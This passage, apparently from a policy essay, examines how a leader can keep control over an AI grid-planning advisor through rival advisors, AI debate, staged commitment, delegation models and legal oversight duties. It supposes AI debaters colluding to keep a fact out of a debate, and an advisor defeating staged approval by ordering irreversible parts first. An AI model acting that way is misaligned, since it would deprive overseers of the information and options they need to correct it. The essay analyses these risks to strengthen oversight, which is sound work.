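The resources include staff, competence and access to the president. George adds in the notes that an analytical staff reporting directly to the president can restrain the advocates' partisan analyses. George also warns that a crisis makes balanced debate both more necessary and harder to hold, and is sceptical of devil's advocates, people who argue against a policy because it is their job. During the Vietnam War, officials tolerated such dissenters but took little notice of them. An AI system instructed to criticise every plan could easily be treated the same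 way.

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George had defined the custodian's job carefully without explaining where the custodian would get the power to do it. A cabinet minister with a large department can bypass the process. George and Eric Stern reviewed the evidence in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices of this kind had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a firm assessment. George was not a neutral judge of his own proposal. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe the opposite danger, which they call polythink. A group whose members see a problem in too many different ways may suffer from conflict, confusion and leaks.

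Under George's conditions, the AI advisor that drew up the grid plan should not choose which rival analyses reach the leader, because it would then be both an advocate and the custodian. The conditions also require comparable resources, which a rival advisor with only the two-page summary lacks, however capable it is.

### How AI debate works

AI researchers have developed a more formal way to set advisors against each other. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either. For the grid, a debate might go like this:

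1. The leader asks which design will cost less.
2. One system argues for the backbone and the other for the regional grids. Their training rewards a system only when the judge sides with it.
3. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has claimed.
4. The leader decides who won, on the basis of the points still in dispute at the end.

The hope is that lying will be harder than exposing a lie. Suppose the first system claims that the backbone will cost 43.6 billion, and the second claims 47.2 billion. The second asks the first to split the thousand assumptions behind its figure in half, and points to the half that contains the mistake. They split that half again, and so on. After ten splits only one assumption is left, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It is the 0.3 chance of late delivery, and the leader can settle the dispute about the whole plan by having someone check that number against the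 shipping records.

The method is less convincing when nobody can locate the mistake. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible-looking parts, and its opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the false part in a reasonable time. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the two systems argue about it. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent uses. The main assumption is that the conclusion does not depend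 on tiny changes in these probabilities. Some real plans would fail this condition, because many small doubts can add up to a decisive one.

### Experiments with debate

The early experiments were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI systems debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable facts.

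The more relevant comparison for the leader is between a debate and a single advisor. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to one advisor who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges again did better with a debate than with a single advisor assigned to a random side. They also did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the debaters had no extra text.

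In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave human judges a harder test, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which many already had strong views. Judges were roughly 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with AI debate than with a single AI advisor. Those who began with sceptical views gained less than those with mainstream ones. A leader who has already announced the backbone may also gain less.

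These comparisons make debate look too good in one respect, because the advisor in them argues for the wrong answer half the time and is useless to someone who simply follows it. The leader's advisor is presumably better than that. Suppose its recommendations are right 95% of the time and she picks the right side of a debate 88% of the time. Before the debate, the odds are 19 to 1 that the advisor is right. If its opponent then convinces her, the odds fall by a factor of about 7, which still leaves a 72% chance that the advisor was right. She should find out more before signing, but if she had to decide immediately, she should still follow the advisor. Debate alone should change her decision only when she trusts the advisor less than she trusts herself as a judge. That may be the case for the most important decisions, since she often can't tell how reliable the advisor is on large and unusual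 plans.

Debate may also work less well as the systems become more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. They compared the systems using Elo ratings, the scale used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would normally win about ten times in eleven, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 14% of the time in the other three. Debate did best of the four, but a 52% success rate is too low for a leader to rely on when deciding whether to approve a national grid.

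### If only one debater has the plan model

In the experiments where debate helped most, both debaters had read the story. The grid advisor's opponent may have only the two pages. In that case, it can't tell which half of the assumptions contains the mistake, and if it guesses at each of the ten divisions, it will reach the right number about once in a thousand debates. Even an opponent that picks the right half 90% of the time will get through all ten divisions only 35% of the time.

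Such an opponent is still useful. It can point out contradictions within the two pages, compare the cost with that of lines in other countries, and ask for the factory's signed contract. It might also have heard about the port. But the advisor decides how to answer, and if the advisor says that the records are incomplete, the opponent cannot show otherwise. The debate gives the leader better questions, but she still depends on the same advisor for the answers.

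Giving the opponent a copy of the plan model would solve much of this, and copying a file costs almost nothing. But the copy would contain any faults in the original data. A second team could build a separate model from its own records. That would cost far more, but the new model might include the option of patching the old grid. The leader could ask for a second model of only the parts that could reverse her choice.

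Having two complete models does not guarantee a real contest. Both systems might do better under their objectives if some fact stayed out of the debate, and they could argue energetically about copper without mentioning that fact. They might not need to communicate to do this, particularly if they are copies of one model and respond to the same material in the same way. Using systems from different developers, and including people among the advocates, makes such collusion less likely.

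### Whether the leader can judge

The judges in these experiments had minutes to hours to decide questions that had a right answer, many of them about a short text. The leader would face a harder question with less time. Like Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, she might not notice when a debater was making things up, and might side with whichever debater made more claims. A fixed word limit for both sides and a rule that she count only evidence her staff have verified should reduce that risk.

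The leader could have three engineers decide whether the evidence supports 0.3 or 0.6 and report only the answer to her. If each engineer independently picks the right side 88% of the time, their majority vote would be right 96% of the time. But engineers who trained together might share a blind spot, just as AI systems do.

A debate between two advisors could not settle how much a power cut in a small village should count. No shipping record bears on that question, and neither advisor can be shown to have lied about it. The advisors can still help the leader by showing what each choice would mean for the villagers and for everyone else's bills, but she has to decide.

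## Arranging decisions so that the leader can refuse

Audits and rival advisors might warn the leader that the transformers will be late, but the warning is useless if the regional design is only a sketch. With the plan model's 0.3 chance of late delivery, committing to the backbone costs 43.6 billion on average. If she could learn the delivery date first and switch to the regional design when the transformers will be late, the average would fall to 41.8 billion (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 46). Saving that 1.8 billion requires both the warning and a regional design that is ready to build, so her control depends partly on how the government arranges the decision.

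### Dividing the work

In the grid example, one advisor gathers the data, writes the plan, judges it and reports on the construction. The government could split these jobs. The statistics office could collect the shipping records, the advisor could write the plan, and a team that answers only to the leader could judge it. The builders would take orders from a ministry, not the advisor.

The main benefit is that the leader is more likely to learn of problems in time, because the people who measure the delays have no plan to defend. Keeping execution separate also protects her ability to change the decision, since an advisor that could place orders might commit the country before she had read the two pages. Kennedy lacked this separation because General Power both directed the planners and commanded the bombers.

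Every handover takes time and loses some knowledge. A planner who never sees the raw records may not notice that two ports define "late" differently. The separation can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. If all four offices use the same AI system to save money, one model will be doing most of the work in each, even though the offices remain formally separate.

### A second copy or a second model

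The leader could also require the advisor to give its whole plan model to another body, which could then find the 0.3 as a well-informed opponent in a debate would. This would also help her learn of it in time. But people who can use the copy are expensive, and each copy gives spies another target. Copies also go out of date. If the advisor revises a random 2% of the assumptions each week and hands over a new copy every 13 weeks, about 23% of the assumptions will have changed by the time the next copy arrives, so the second body needs each revision on the day the advisor makes it.

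The US Congress went further and built a separate source of estimates. In the early 1970s it relied heavily on the president's budget office for estimates of what government programmes would cost. During a dispute with Richard Nixon, who was refusing to spend money Congress had approved, it passed the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The act created the Congressional Budget Office, which makes its own economic forecasts and estimates what bills will cost, but does not recommend policies. Congressional leaders appoint its director.

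The office has contradicted presidents when their own party controlled Congress. In 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and Congress, it estimated that Bill Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its first years, although the White House had said the plan would reduce it. With a copy of the White House's model, Congress could have seen what the White House had assumed, but it probably would not have learned that the White House should have counted something differently.

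The office still gets much of its data from the agencies whose programmes it studies, and it can't make Congress use its figures. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured a tax bill against a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, so extending them seemed to cost almost nothing. Congress had the office's estimate on the usual basis, more than 3 trillion dollars, in time to act on it.

### Something to choose instead

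A leader can change a decision only if there is another option she could accept. If she formally demands alternatives, advisors can offer options that hardly differ, as Kennedy's 14 did, or a weak one that makes the favourite look good. It would be safer to have a different team develop the regional design until it is ready to build, and to pay the factory a deposit to hold its production slots. If that costs 300 million, it is worth doing when the chance of a decisive warning coming in time is more than one in six, because the warning and the design together save 1.8 billion.

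She also needs a workable default, meaning a tolerable outcome if she refuses every plan. Suppose a refusal now would leave the old grid to fail, at a cost of 15 billion, before she could get a better plan. She should then sign any plan that is less than 15 billion worse than the better one, so an advisor that favoured a bad plan could get it signed if it fell within that margin. If the country could keep the old grid running for 2 billion while the planners tried again, the margin would shrink to 2 billion.

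A default gets worse when people save money by not maintaining it. Nobody wants to repair lines that the new plan will replace, so the operator postpones the work, and each postponement makes it more expensive for the leader to refuse the plan. The repair budget for the old grid should therefore continue until the new one works, even though the spending will look wasteful if all goes well.

### Committing in stages

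The leader could also approve only the first stage of the backbone and wait for the first transformers before approving the rest. Suppose that the first shipment reliably shows whether the others will be late, that switching designs at that point costs nothing extra, and that the wait costs 500 million. If the estimate of 0.3 is right, staging costs 42.3 billion on average, compared with 43.6 billion for committing at once. If the true figure is 0.6, staging costs 44.1 billion on average, compared with 47.2 billion. Staging therefore protects her against an error in the estimate even if nobody finds it.

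This works only while she has spent little on parts that the other design can't use. If the transformers are late, the backbone will cost 52 billion in total, and the regional grids would cost 46 billion from scratch. Once she has spent more than 6 billion on parts that only the backbone can use, finishing it is cheaper than switching, even with the delay. An advisor could therefore defeat the arrangement by ordering the most expensive of these parts first. For each stage, the leader should ask how much she will already have spent on such parts when the news arrives.

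She should also agree beforehand on the signs of failure, for example that four transformers must be in port by 1 March. Suppose a project on course misses this date 10% of the time, and one heading for a long delay misses it 80% of the time. A miss should then raise the probability of a long delay from 0.3 to about 0.77, well above the 0.5 at which the regional grids become the better choice. Customs officers can count the transformers, so she doesn't have to ask the advisor.

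Such dates tend to slip. The first miss will have a good excuse, perhaps a storm, and the advisor may be able to produce a convincing excuse that nobody can check. The contract could require work to stop after a missed date unless the leader signs a new approval. She could still accept the excuse, but the builders could not continue while she decided. This rule helps her act on what she learns, but it would also hold up a good project after a real storm.

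### Analysts who can work without the advisor

All of these arrangements need people who can form their own views. These people help the leader learn of mistakes and give her some way to carry on if she switches off the advisor. Their estimates will often be worse than the advisor's, so it will be easy to argue for cutting their salaries.

Analysts can lose their independence while they are still in their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) describes experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people largely stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI answer was available. They answered far more questions, got them right less often, and became much more confident. Analysts should therefore write down their own estimate of the delivery risk before they see the advisor's, and record when they have no basis for one.

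Staff turnover slowly reduces the team's ability to work without the advisor. If a tenth of the analysts leave each year and their replacements never learn to work unaided, fewer than half of the team will be able to do so after seven years. Regular exercises without the advisor would slow this decline. They would also show the leader how much worse the unaided work was, which she needs to know before she relies on that work in an emergency.

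### The case for letting the advisor decide

The leader may do better by letting the advisor decide than by keeping the decision herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares a leader who delegates to a better-informed advisor with one who asks for its advice and then decides. He finds that the leader should delegate unless the difference between her aims and the advisor's is large compared with her uncertainty.

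The reason goes back to the cheap-talk example, in which the advisor could describe the need for backup power only in vague messages. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works out the leader's average squared error in that model, with the need measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and the advisor's bias written as *b*. If the leader delegates, the advisor always overshoots by *b*, so she loses *b*². If she decides on the basis of *N* possible messages, her average loss is

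1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the messages divided the scale into equal parts. The second arises because the advisor will report honestly only if the parts are unequal. With the earlier bias of 0.05 and three messages, she loses about 0.016. If she delegates, she loses 0.0025, less than a sixth as much. The advisor's choice is always slightly wrong by her standards, but it uses everything the advisor knows.

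Delegating is worse than ignoring the advisor only when the advisor's bias exceeds 1/(2√3), or about 0.29, which is also the typical error the leader would make alone. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.29, the advisor's messages contain no useful information, yet she should still let it decide. This is a strong argument against keeping decisions, because an advisor with a bias of 0.29 wants 2.9 gigawatts too much on a 10-gigawatt scale.

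In Dessein's model, even keeping a veto typically leaves the leader worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. To avoid a veto, the advisor may propose what she will accept instead of what the facts support. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which a veto is better than delegation, however much their aims differ, if it makes the advisor drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. The value of a veto therefore depends on how often the advisor would do something bad without it, which the leader in the grid example doesn't know.

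Delegation also has less of an advantage when the advisor's research costs money. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011), a preliminary study, models an expert who pays for each piece of evidence. Delegation was best only for a fairly small range of moderate biases. When the bias was small, the leader did better to ask for advice and make the decision herself, partly because she could refuse to listen unless the expert had investigated thoroughly. She did better to do the research herself if the bias was large. An AI advisor can read records cheaply, but surveying the route for a power line still costs money.

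### When the bias is unknown

To use Dessein's rule, the leader has to know roughly how large the advisor's bias is. Suppose she thinks the advisor wants half a gigawatt too much, but it may want 6 gigawatts too much. If she delegates and the bias is 6, her squared error is 36. If she ignores the advisor and buys 5 gigawatts, her squared error averages 8.3 whatever the bias is. She should not delegate if she thinks the large bias has more than about a 23% chance. The true limit may be lower, because she might learn something from the advisor's messages if she keeps the decision herself.

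A ceiling on what the advisor may buy would reduce the danger. Ottaviani, following earlier work by Holmström, shows that the best ceiling is the top of the scale minus the bias, but a cautious leader might set it lower. A ceiling of 7.5 gigawatts cuts her typical error from 6 gigawatts to 3.6 if the bias is large, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 if the bias is small. When a bias of a given size is equally likely in either direction, and not too large, Ottaviani finds that she does better to keep the decision herself, follow moderate recommendations and trim extreme ones.

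A leader who signs whatever the advisor recommends can lose far more than one who formally delegates the decision. Suppose the advisor serves many leaders and can't tell which of them take its reports literally and which correct for its bias. In the simplest version of Ottaviani's model, which puts no limit on purchases, the advisor then exaggerates to all of them. If nine leaders in ten make the correction, an advisor with a bias of half a gigawatt overstates the need by 5 gigawatts. The nine subtract the 5 and learn the true need, while the tenth buys 5 gigawatts too much. If she had delegated the decision, the advisor would have bought only half a gigawatt too much.

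A mistake about the bias does much more harm when the decision is irreversible. Suppose the leader rents backup power by the month for 100 months and would discover a bias of 6 gigawatts after the first month. She could then reverse the decision, so delegating would be worth trying even if she thought the large bias was 96% likely. If she is buying power stations that will last for forty years, the limit is the original 23%. This approach has the weakness shown in *AI 2027*, where a good record on short-term decisions made staff readier to defer on strategy. The same weakness may affect *AI as Strategist*, which proposes giving AI systems more control as they prove effective. A good record on one kind of decision should count mainly towards trusting the AI with more decisions of that kind.

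### Oversight duties in law

Some legislators have tried to secure control by requiring human oversight. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output.

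These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The list includes safety components used in running an electricity supply, but it doesn't obviously include an advisor that plans a new grid for a head of government.

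Even if it did, the article would restore the three parts of control unevenly. The power to disregard the advice and stop the system would help the leader change the decision. But she would not learn about the 0.3 from an instruction to interpret the two pages correctly, and the article gives her no source of facts outside the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the burden on the companies that build the systems, because the bias also depends on the setting in which people use them. It also finds the awareness duty difficult to enforce. A court could check much more easily whether a warning about automation bias appeared on the screen than whether a minister had taken it in.

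In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded from the evidence that people can't do what the policies ask. He also argues that the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. Oversight is also harder because overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as Green notes in a comment quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

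Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The agency could go ahead only if the public approved its case through a democratic process. For the grid, officials could plant serious flaws in ten old plans and see how many the leader's staff catch from two-page summaries. If the staff catch only one, the government shouldn't describe their signatures as a safeguard.

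This seems right for tools that a government could do without. It is harder to apply when the human alternative is also badly overseen, as the nuclear planners were. Public review would also be difficult for military plans, but a government could run the test in secret and show the results to a parliamentary committee.

### What boards stop hearing

Procedures like these assume that people bring problems to whoever oversees them. Ferreira and Li study how AI changes this in companies, where a board of directors both advises the chief executive and decides whether to replace her. In their model, the chief executive tries to assess a possible deal. If she can't, she may ask the board, which gives good advice but learns that she needed help. Without AI, a chief executive who assessed the first deal alone has a two-thirds chance of being able to assess the next one alone, and one who failed has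 a one-third chance. A request for help is therefore useful evidence of her ability, and the board hears of the deal only if she asks.

A private AI advisor gives her an alternative to asking the board. Suppose a successful deal earns her a bonus of 10 and keeping her job is worth 15. The board would solve her problem 90% of the time. Without AI, she gains 9 on average by asking the board, so she will ask as long as the risk of dismissal is below 60%. If an AI system would solve the problem 60% of the time, the board's help is worth only 3 more to her, and she will ask only if the risk is below 20%.

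Ferreira and Li conclude that shareholders respond by choosing friendlier boards, which are less likely to dismiss a chief executive who admits to a problem. Chief executives then keep sharing information, but some poor ones also keep their jobs. Giving the board its own AI only partly helps. To reverse the effect, AI would have to improve the directors' abilities much more than the chief executive's. In a related 2026 model by Chen and Han, which Ferreira and Li summarise, AI gives biased chief executives more precise information, which gives them more room to make biased decisions. Companies can limit the damage by changing contracts, though this has drawbacks.

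Both results are theoretical and have not been tested on real boards. AI can also help in Ferreira and Li's model, where making a chief executive more skilled raises the company's value. But the same incentive could affect a cabinet. The leader in the grid example heard about the port closure from her transport minister. If he had worked out the repairs with his own AI advisor, he might never have mentioned it. By Ferreira and Li's reasoning, she would have to make it safer for ministers to admit that they are stuck, even though she would sometimes keep a weak minister as a result.
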